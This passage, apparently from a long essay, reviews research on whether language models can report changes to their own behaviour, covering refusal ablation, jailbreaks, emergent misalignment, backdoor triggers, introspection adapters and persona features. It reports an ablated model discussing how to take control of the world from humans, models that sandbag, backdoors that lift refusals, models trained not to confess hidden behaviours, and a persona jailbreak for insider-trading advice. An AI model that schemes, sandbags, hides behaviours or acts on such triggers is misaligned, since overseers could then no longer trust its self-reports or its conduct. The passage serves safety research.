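Kabir and Tiganj asked neutral questions. *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, is closer to a jailbreak, where the prompt itself introduces the idea of freedom. The experiment used Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is about four times the size of Kabir and Tiganj's models, and a refusal-ablated version that someone else had published. Two copies of the same version talked to each other for up to 50 turns. The first copy received an opening message from the experimenter, and the second saw only the first copy's replies.

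The original model and the ablated version received the same seven opening messages, which allows the comparison that a likelihood ratio requires. One message was a neutral control, and two offered the model freedom in general terms. Three told it that it was free from its training or that its constraints were gone, and the last invited it to scheme, deceive or do harm. The claim that its constraints were gone was roughly true for the ablated version but false for the original.

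The author then trained simple classifiers to tell which version had produced a transcript. For one of the general offers of freedom, where both versions tended to drift into repeated farewells, a classifier based on words and word pairs was right 80.4% of the time. One based on message lengths and how often the conversation got stuck was right 55.4% of the time, close to guessing. If the word classifier was wrong equally often on both versions, a result of "ablated" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.804/0.196, or about 4.1. That would raise a 10% probability that the transcript came from the ablated model to about 31%.

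This is better evidence than any of the self-descriptions in Kabir and Tiganj's sample, but it doesn't come from what the models said about their rules. The words listed as best identifying the original model include "fascinating", and those for the ablated one include "unified" and "silicon". A classifier can use such habits of style even if the model knows nothing about itself. The author also warns that the edit may have accidentally changed the model's style in ways unrelated to refusal.

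The transcripts became easier to tell apart as the opening messages became more harmful. When invited to scheme and deceive, the original model quickly raised safety concerns, while the ablated one began discussing how to take control of the world from humans. This is a difference in behaviour, and the author notes that it is unsurprising given the explicit invitation. The author drew no firm conclusion from the experiment.

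The analysis also doesn't report how often each version agreed that its constraints were gone, the figure most relevant to a jailbroken model's announcement. Someone could count this from the transcripts, which the author has published.

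## When self-descriptions follow a change made by training

Some fine-tuned models correctly describe a change in their behaviour, although nobody trained them to. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without any text that described it, and then asked the models about themselves. As Lindsey recounts, a model that had learned to make risky decisions described its predisposition when choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking". Another model, trained on insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness.

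### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. In the first, Google's Gemma 2 9B learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. The researchers then asked it questions, including whether it preferred risk or safety and how it would rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. In the second, a Qwen coding model learned to write insecure code and then answered questions about how secure its code was. In the third, a larger Gemma model learned to steer a user into saying a secret word and then answered questions about what the word was.

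Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how little of the model had to change. They fine-tuned with adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original weights alone. A layer with weights *W* and input *x* then computes

*h* = (*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*)*x*,

where *A* and *B* are the trained matrices, *α* sets the strength of the change and *r*, the rank, limits its complexity. At rank 1, *B* is a single column of numbers and *A* a single row. The adapter can then only add the same pattern *B* to the layer's output, more strongly for some inputs than for others. An even simpler change adds a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, whatever the input. The table gives the share of answers that matched the trained behaviour.

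| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | First secret word | Second secret word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Trained steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 figures come from the best-performing layer, so they are slightly inflated. To judge any of these shares, we also need to know how often a model without the behaviour gives the same answer. Bozoukov and colleagues provide a rough substitute for that rate. When they steered a model with a vector for insecure code and asked about risk, 10–11% of the answers counted as self-aware. When they steered with a vector for risk and asked about code, 18–22% did. With these shares as baselines, the likelihood ratio is about 9 for "I take risks" and about 4 for "my code is insecure", far above any in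 Kabir and Tiganj's interviews with jailbroken models.

The vectors for the two behaviours had almost nothing in common, and removing one from the other barely changed the answers. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of a general mechanism by which a model monitors itself. A pattern that represents risk may simply make both risky choices and the word "risk" more likely, just as Lindsey's injected pattern for "love" could produce that word without the model registering anything. Lindsey, however, argues that such reports require privileged access and that the steering result suggests a partly introspective mechanism. The reports meet two of Lindsey's four conditions, since they are accurate and depend on the change. It is still unclear whether the model registers its tendency before describing it.

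### Preferences that nobody could guess

A stricter test uses behaviour that has no one-word name. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options according to randomly generated weights, such as how much a certain buyer cares about price or noise. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't report them accurately by relying on a theory of what people usually value, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did. According to Singh and colleagues, the reported weights correlated with those driving the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in new domains. It also raised the correlations for preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

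Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied how this ability develops. They trained Qwen3 models to choose for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights *p*₁ to *p*₅ for five attributes of a product. The value of a product *x* to a character is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ),

so each attribute counts by its position within its range, multiplied by its weight. From the model's choices, the researchers estimated the weights it was actually using. In a separate conversation, they asked it to state the weights, and correlated the two sets.

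Partway through training, the weights behind the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with the ones it used at only 0.25. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a self-report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well, but their stated weights never became accurate, and those of two models correlated negatively with their behaviour.

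Atkinson and colleagues found that information about preferences had moved to earlier layers in the model whose reports were accurate. They suggest that this information must be available early enough for the parts of the model that produce words to use it. When they let only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model change, its reports became markedly more accurate. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, they also compared the parts of a trained adapter that mattered for choosing with the parts that mattered for reporting. The similarity between these parts averaged 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones.

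Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one can describe its behaviour. If the same is true of refusals, an experimenter can't tell from a jailbroken model's compliance whether its statements about that compliance are informed.

### Self-ratings after emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It resembles a jailbreak more than a trained taste for lotteries does, and it has produced the most striking evidence of accurate self-report. This evidence comes from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Laurène Vaugrante, Anietta Weckauff and Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, then tried to reverse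 the misalignment by training the models on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, this made 15 models.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts ten times each, had GPT-4.1 rate the replies, and kept only the most harmful reply to each prompt. To measure self-assessment, they asked each model whether it was, for example, harmless or harmful. They asked this in four ways: as a choice between two words, as a number from 0 to 10, as agreement with a statement, and indirectly. In the indirect version, they told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, then noted which language it used.

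The table gives measured harm followed by self-rated harmfulness, both from 0 to 1.

| Version | Full size | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Insecure code | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.27 |
| Wrong trivia, then realigned | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.17 |
| Insecure code, then realigned | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.31 |

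All six misaligned models rated themselves at 0.24 or higher, and no original model rated itself above 0.06. Adding one imaginary answer of each kind to both groups, as for Kabir and Tiganj's small sample, gives a likelihood ratio of (7/8)/(1/5), or about 4.4. A self-rating of 0.24 or more would then raise the probability that a model is misaligned rather than original from 10% to about 33%. This estimate is rough because the cut-off comes from the same data.

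### What a correlation over 15 models can carry

Vaugrante and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.79 between measured and self-rated harm. To calculate it, one ranks the 15 models by each measure and takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. Then

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For the figures behind the table, Σ*d*² is 116 and *n* is 15, so *ρ* = 1 − 696/3,360, or 0.79.

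Even for 15 independent models, the 95% interval would be wide, from roughly 0.45 to 0.93. These models are not independent, because they descend from three originals and each realigned model is a further-trained copy of a misaligned one. The correlation also comes largely from differences between groups, since the originals score lowest on both measures and the trivia models highest. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.78 among the six misaligned models alone and about 0.41 among the six realigned ones. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual test of significance.

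A rank correlation can also be high despite serious errors, because ranks don't reflect the size of differences. Realignment reduced the nano trivia model's measured harm only from 0.73 to 0.60, but its self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17. It was then more harmful than the full-size model trained on insecure code, yet that model rated itself much higher, at 0.59. Averaged over the three sizes, realignment cut the trivia models' measured harm by about 40% and their self-ratings by over 75%. Vaugrante and colleagues emphasise that the self-ratings shifted back, but the ratings shifted much further than the behaviour did. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated how well realignment worked.

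A single harm score also leaves out differences in the type of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight types of misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. An accurate self-description would have to reflect those differences, and a correlation between two overall scores can't show whether a model's self-description does.

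The correlation shows that training can change self-ratings in this family of models even when nobody designed it to. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend using self-ratings to supplement behavioural tests, but they warn that a deceptive model might describe itself falsely and that training could teach a model to call itself misaligned without any introspection.

### Hidden triggers

A model may also have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Some backdoors work as jailbreaks, so the model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the trigger is present. To report the backdoor when asked, such a model would need to know about a change that has no effect in that conversation.

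Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted five kinds of backdoor in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked the models to guess their own triggers. They scored each guess by dividing the number of parts it shared with the real trigger by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. For a two-word trigger, a guess with one correct word and one wrong word scores 1/3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the first two models they examined scored 0. One possible explanation is the "reversal curse", in which a model learns that a trigger leads to a behaviour but often can't work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Shen and colleagues then added training examples in reverse order, but even the best of 200 guesses averaged 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other. According to Shen and colleagues, Betley's group had more success with reversed examples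 on larger models and simpler backdoors.

Reinforcement learning raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1.00, with each score now based on the best of only five guesses. In four of the five cases, success came suddenly after brief training. Shen and colleagues describe this as the emergence of self-awareness, but a guided search would produce the same result. For each guess, the program inserted the proposed trigger into several requests, tested whether the backdoored model misbehaved, and gave a higher reward the more often it did. The coding model also earned rewards for phrases that nobody had planted but that happened to produce insecure code.

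Anyone able to run the backdoored model could conduct such a search. An experimenter could test whether self-knowledge helped by training a second model, without the backdoor, to guess the first model's trigger for the same rewards. If the second model learned just as quickly, the first model gained no advantage from having the backdoor itself.

### Training a model to report its changes

Other researchers train self-report directly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small changes to a model's weights, each of which gave the model a favourite topic that it mentioned only after a trigger. They used 4,660 changes to train a single adapter that made the altered model name its topic, and kept 100 for testing. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers to a direct question scored 1.21 without the adapter and 4.76 with it. The adapter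 also worked on a kind of trigger it had not been trained on. But this adapter and one trained to make a model summarise news it had learned were each useless for the other's task.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a much wider range of behaviours. They built models with known behaviours in eight categories, including harmful role play, hidden triggers and harmless quirks. Writing *M* for the original model and Δᵢ for the change that implants behaviour *i*, they trained one adapter *A* to minimise the average of

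−log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*),

where *x* is a question about the model's behaviour and *y* a correct description. The same *A* has to work with every Δᵢ, so it can't succeed by memorising one answer. A second stage of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to confess to them. An AI agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

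In one test by Shenoy and colleagues, the adapter came close to accurately reporting lifted restrictions. They built nine models that answered harmful requests in encrypted text but behaved normally in plain text. Another model then used the adapter's answers to make five guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. The guesses included the loss of refusals in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter never mentioned the encryption, but its training had included neither encrypted text nor the removal of refusals.

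The main weakness of introspection adapters is false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway, especially on the original model. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them, and in 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that did not sandbag. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so a report of sandbagging would raise a 10% prior probability to about 19%. The adapter's descriptions of the sandbagging also followed the format of its training examples rather than the models' actual behaviour.

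The choice of training examples also affects the reports. Correct reports of misalignment on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6% when models with harmless roles were added to the training. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harm. If so, its answers partly reflect what fine-tuned models are usually like, much as the shoppers' explanations reflected common theories about stockings.

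Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3 14B, adding one fixed pattern at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. That shows the information is easy to reach, though a probe can also extract information that a model never uses. The paper does not claim that its adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

### Changes that nobody intended

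In these studies, researchers chose which behaviours to implant in the models. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can report this weakening. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from the public site Hugging Face. In each of 13 categories, they compared each version's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the original model's. They labelled a rise of at least 0.08 "riskier", a fall of at least 0.08 "safer", and anything in between "unchanged".

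The next table gives the percentage of correct labels for fine-tuned models that were not used to train the adapters. "New categories" are types of harm that were also absent from that training.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
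| Always giving the commonest training label | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Adapter that processes the weight change separately | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Models that answered without an adapter did worse than chance. A question about a shift is harder than one about a current tendency, because answering it requires information about how the model behaved before fine-tuning as well as how it behaves now. The fine-tuned model has no copy of the original model to consult. The best adapter, designed by Yoshida and colleagues, comes closer to having one because it takes the original layer's output and the effect of fine-tuning as separate inputs. This makes it more like a measuring instrument attached to the model than a model reflecting on itself. Even so, it scored only 1 to 8 points higher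 than always guessing the most common label. When the fine-tuned models were familiar and only the categories were new, the probe had the best average score.

Directly asking a chatbot fine-tuned for an ordinary purpose whether it has become less safe is therefore a poor test, at least for models of this size.

### Why some models report a change and others do not

The misaligned GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as harmful, whereas most of Kabir and Tiganj's jailbroken Qwen models denied being less safe than a typical assistant. The jailbroken models had also become harmful across many categories, so the difference doesn't seem to arise because broader changes are easier to notice. Model size may matter, since Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports only in their largest Qwen3 model, but Bozoukov's 9-billion-parameter Gemma described its appetite for risk perfectly.

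In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the same model, Qwen 2.5 32B, separately on six kinds of bad data. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more. The versions trained on risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time. But when the researchers counted only the worst of ten replies to each question, the security and legal versions gave harmful replies to 97% and 92% of the questions, about as many as the three that chose the misaligned AI (87–93%). The insecure-code version gave harmful replies to 65%. Neither model size nor the amount of harmful behaviour can explain why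 the self-descriptions differed.

A shifted self-image might explain why a model's self-description follows a change made by training. Under the persona selection model, one account of fine-tuning, a model learns many characters in its first phase of training, and later training selects among them. If the model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, that advice is evidence that the assistant is a character who means harm. If the model takes on that character, it will also describe itself as harmful, because that is what such a character would say. As Weckauff and colleagues point out, the model can do this without access to its internal state. The self-description would be correct, but only because the same character produces both the behaviour and the words.

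Training a model to comply with harmful requests may not suggest a malicious character, since an eager assistant would comply too. That could explain why Kabir and Tiganj's models kept describing themselves as safe. It explains the legal and security versions less well, because bad legal or security advice seems just as malicious as bad medical advice. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. Their preliminary measurements support this. In every model, the directions in activation space for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so one could change without the other.

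Self-reports can also carry traces of a change that readers would miss. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers collected self-reports from a misaligned GPT-4.1. These reports differed from the original model's and were generally inconsistent. Fine-tuning the original model on them made it misaligned too, mainly in tasks where it acted as an agent. Fine-tuning on the original model's own reports had no similar effect.

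The wording of the question explains some of the disagreement between studies. Bozoukov's Qwen coding model usually said that its code was insecure, but the Qwen that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code never identified itself as a misaligned AI. The studies used different models and different questions, and a model may correctly describe the narrow behaviour in its training data without connecting it to a broad label. Answers from the same model also vary with the format of the question. The three versions that always chose the aligned description still rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment on other questions, compared with 0.04 for the unaltered Qwen. Among the GPT-4.1 models trained on wrong trivia, self-rated misalignment was highest when they chose between two words and lowest when they gave a number. Vaugrante and colleagues also tried open questions about what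 the models would do if free of all guidelines, the kind that most resembles a jailbreak prompt. They stopped using these questions as a measure because many answers were ambiguous or random. The published examples include "World Domination", a common goal of machines in fiction.

The remaining possibility is that some misaligned models simply prefer harmful answers, even to questions about themselves. Weckauff and colleagues found some evidence for this when they showed each model one of its own replies beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The version trained on financial advice picked its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was very harmful, but performed at or below chance when it was harmless. The version trained on insecure code picked its own harmless replies 97% of the time and its own very harmful ones only 14% of the time. A model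 that recognised its own writing would do well with both kinds of reply. These models seem to have chosen the reply that suited a character, a harmful one for the model trained on financial advice and a harmless one for the model trained on insecure code.

An even simpler version of this explanation could apply to the GPT-4.1 trivia models. They had learned to give wrong answers, and a model that normally calls itself good would answer wrongly by calling itself "evil". Their answers to a questionnaire about moral values also tended towards the opposite of the original model's, while the models trained on insecure code changed less consistently. An experimenter could test this by asking the trivia models whether a typical AI assistant is good or evil, and whether they themselves are a language model or a person. If they got those questions wrong too, their admission of harmfulness would be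 another wrong answer that happened to be true. The explanation can't account for the reports of random preference weights, where no answer is more harmful than another and reversing the usual answer would not produce the right numbers.

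## Whether playing a character changes what the model represents

If a jailbroken model is only playing a freed machine, its words should change much more than its internal representation of what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this prediction by having models take on 15 personas whose mistakes are well documented. Ten were historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

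Both sets of claims are false today, so a model using its modern knowledge should represent them as equally false. If taking on a persona changed what the model represents as true, it should begin to represent as true the errors that the persona believes, but not those that the persona rejects.

### Reading truth from activations

To train a truth probe, Sturgeon and colleagues gave a model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its activations at the end of each one. They then fitted a standard probe, which computes a raw score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* from a statement's activations *h*.

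Raw scores from different models are not on the same scale, so the researchers calibrated each probe with

*t* = (*s* − *m*₀) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀),

where *m*₀ is the average raw score of false statements and *m*₁ that of true ones. An average falsehood then scores 0 and an average truth scores 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m*₀ is −2 and *m*₁ is 3. A statement with a raw score of −1 gets 0.2. If training raises its raw score to 1 and the averages stay the same, it gets 0.6, a shift of +0.4. Fine-tuning can also turn the truth direction itself, so the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. Prompting leaves the weights alone, so for prompted models they kept the original probe.

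The truth probe may partly respond to how plausible a statement sounds. After fine-tuning on a persona, false statements the persona would believe averaged 0.43, far above ordinary falsehoods, but they had scored nearly as high before the training. Statements true both in the persona's time and today averaged 0.86. A separate probe distinguished the errors the persona would believe from those it would reject with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not just detecting what the persona would endorse.

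### What the historical characters changed

When a system prompt described the person to Llama 3.3 70B, the model answered every question about its name, birthplace, era and occupation in character. What it represented as true changed little. The prompt lowered the probe's raw scores for all kinds of statements, even simple truths, but this means little because formatting alone can shift every score. Scores for the believed errors fell least. They fell less than scores for the rejected errors in all 15 personas, but the two sets stayed close together.

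Giving the model examples was a weaker method. After it was shown 32 questions and answers about a person's life, none of which named the person, the model adopted that person's identity in 50.4% of its answers.

The researchers also changed the weights in two ways. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training trained it to follow a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview, and then on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, and tested the resulting model on false statements such as denials of historical atrocities.

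Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a model would stand by the false claims. In the challenge test, they wrote a claim into the conversation as the model's own reply, then objected that many experts disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model's next reply defended the claim, withdrew it or hedged. A second test asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

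| Change to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The persona-tuned model could withdraw a claim when there was reason to. It defended 64.9% of statements that were true both then and now, but only 14.2% of the believed errors and 0.5% of the rejected errors. It often withdrew an error without leaving the role. When playing Darwin, for example, it could give up one of his mistakes and keep talking like him.

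The figures for the two deeper changes are less comparable than they appear in the table. The +0.124 for Open Character Training is how much believed errors rose relative to rejected ones at layer 30 of Llama's 80. In a separate check, a probe trained on plain text performed at chance on chat-formatted text at that layer but worked well at layer 56, where the relative rise was +0.201. With the original model's probe, the rise at layer 56 was only +0.04, or +0.39 after recalibration. All these estimates are positive, so Open Character Training probably did shift what the model represents as true, but the exact size of the shift is uncertain. Persona fine-tuning produced almost no relative rise at layer 56.

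The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only two of 13 categories of statement, denial of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The 56% covers all 13, and the published shifts across those average about +0.11. The misaligned models also defended false claims about neutral subjects, such as which mountain is the highest, so the challenge test partly measured a general reluctance to back down. Even so, the misaligned Llama defended false claims more often than true ones (56% against 35%), while the original model defended true claims more often. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role play either. Llama trained to be the mathematician Ada Lovelace, with the same number of examples and the same settings, defended 3.3% of her era's errors, while the misaligned model defended 45.8% of the false claims in its own test.

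A model that rates itself harmful after such training may therefore have changed in more than how it talks. But none of these statements was about the model itself. The closest were claims that AI systems should dominate people. These shifted by +0.12 in Llama and −0.10 in the smaller Qwen3 8B, so there is no consistent sign that misaligned models came to represent such claims as true.

### The Assistant Axis

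A truth probe could miss a large internal change of some other kind. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character itself in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as its ordinary self. They averaged the activations for each role and computed

*v* = (average for the ordinary assistant) − (average over all fully played roles).

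The direction *v* is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model's current state resembles that of the usual assistant. When the researchers looked for the main way the roles differed, they found nearly the same direction in all three models, with evaluators and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

Jailbreaks that assign a persona move models along this axis. In one conversation, the user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen gave unethical information, and its activations were far from the assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, while requests for explanations and practical advice, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved them back. After enough of these requests, the activations returned to the assistant's normal range, and Qwen,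 which had answered all the earlier harmful requests, refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

The weights never changed, and no one told Qwen to drop the role. If the model had announced at the start that its restrictions were gone for good, a few ordinary questions would have been enough to prove it wrong. This is a single conversation, but a larger experiment points the same way. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time depending on the model; the same harmful questions without a jailbreak succeeded 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The researchers then set a floor under the model's position on the axis by changing its activations *h* to

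*h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0).

If the position *h*·*v* is below the floor *τ*, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to the floor; otherwise it changes nothing. Setting the floor at a typical value for the assistant cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their scores on tests of ability. The axis therefore has some causal influence on whether a persona jailbreak works.

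Distance from the assistant doesn't identify which character the model is playing. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In the broker conversation, Qwen still accepted the role with the floor in place, but it refused the harmful requests or steered them towards legal alternatives. A model can therefore speak as a character without behaving as the character would, and it could still claim to have no rules and then refuse a request.

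A question about the model's rules can move the model along the axis. Lu and colleagues analysed 15,000 user messages and found that the latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall. Technical questions and requests for edits kept models near the assistant end. Complaints that the model was hiding behind its training constraints were among the messages that moved them away. A user who presses a chatbot to admit its restrictions may therefore help bring out the character that claims to have none.

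These conversations had at most 15 turns, an AI model played the user, and none of the three models was a frontier model. Even routine work may not keep a model in its usual character in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described their identity.

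### Features for particular characters

The Assistant Axis measures distance from one character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a more specific signal with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code and looked for features that had become more active. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters.

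The same feature also responds to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts posted online and 15,000 benign instructions, and had another model pick out the jailbreaks that asked for a rule-breaking persona. The feature's highest activation on each prompt separated persona jailbreaks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a random persona jailbreak scored higher than a random benign prompt 96% of the time. It separated persona jailbreaks from other types of jailbreak, such as requests disguised as historical research, with an AUROC of 0.93.

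This shows that GPT-4o represents the requested character, but not that it goes on to play it, because the researchers measured the feature on the prompts and the labels came from a model that had read only the same text. In steering experiments, they artificially strengthened the feature in an unaltered GPT-4o, which then recommended illegal acts more often but did not make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. At least in this model, a switch to a malicious character can happen without a loss of factual accuracy.

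Wang and colleagues also saw misaligned models adopt such characters without being prompted to. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding incorrect answers, and the models' written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to characters from well-known jailbreak prompts. If such a model said it was free of its rules, that could be true of its training even if the model was speaking as a stock character.

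In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning can teach a model a character, a stable disposition that affects its replies on every subject but may stay inactive until something triggers it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers to everyday questions written by an "evil" assistant. This hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them.

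After training, prompts that suited the evil character got usable harmful content from Llama 76% of the time and from Qwen 81% of the time, compared with at most 1% for the original models. In another version, the researchers tied the character to a secret trigger. Attacks that included the trigger succeeded 89% of the time on Llama and 95% on Qwen. The models still refused at least 95% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

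Su and colleagues also measured how strongly the trained Qwen's activations pointed along a direction for evil character. Successful jailbreaks had high readings, while harmful requests that the model refused stayed near the baseline. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The difference is also not very surprising, because they averaged the activations over the model's replies, and any measure of malice should be higher for the text of a malicious reply than for a polite refusal.

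### Facts about the world and claims about the speaker

In the results so far, asking a model to play a character changes its position on the Assistant Axis and activates features for that character, and both changes affect its behavior. Its represented facts about the world mostly stay the same. *Social Priors* (2026) found a consistent result in versions of Qwen3 32B that researchers had fine-tuned on different descriptions of AI users. The training moved the models away from the assistant end of the axis, but holding them near that end did not change which of the trained-in claims they endorsed.

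In the small model Gemma 3 4B, role play seems to add to the usual assistant features rather than replace them. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the model replying as itself, playing four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and writing stories. Features for typical assistant habits, such as offering help, were active on average in 82% of ordinary replies and 57% of persona replies, but in almost none of the stories. Another feature, which seems to mark immersion in a fiction, was active in 8% of ordinary replies and over 90% of replies for every persona.

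The main evidence against a tidy division between character and facts comes from Google DeepMind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and trained a probe to tell the factual answer from the false one. For a set of questions, they then added up the margin

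*φ*(question, factual answer) − *φ*(question, false answer),

where *φ* is the probe's score. A positive total means that the probe still ranks the factual answers higher, and a negative one means that the ranking has flipped.

After the user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included only a few reversed answers, a probe trained only on ordinary questions scored false answers to basic science questions as more factual than true ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the conversation called for, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that a new probe would have to rely on something that did not depend on the instruction.

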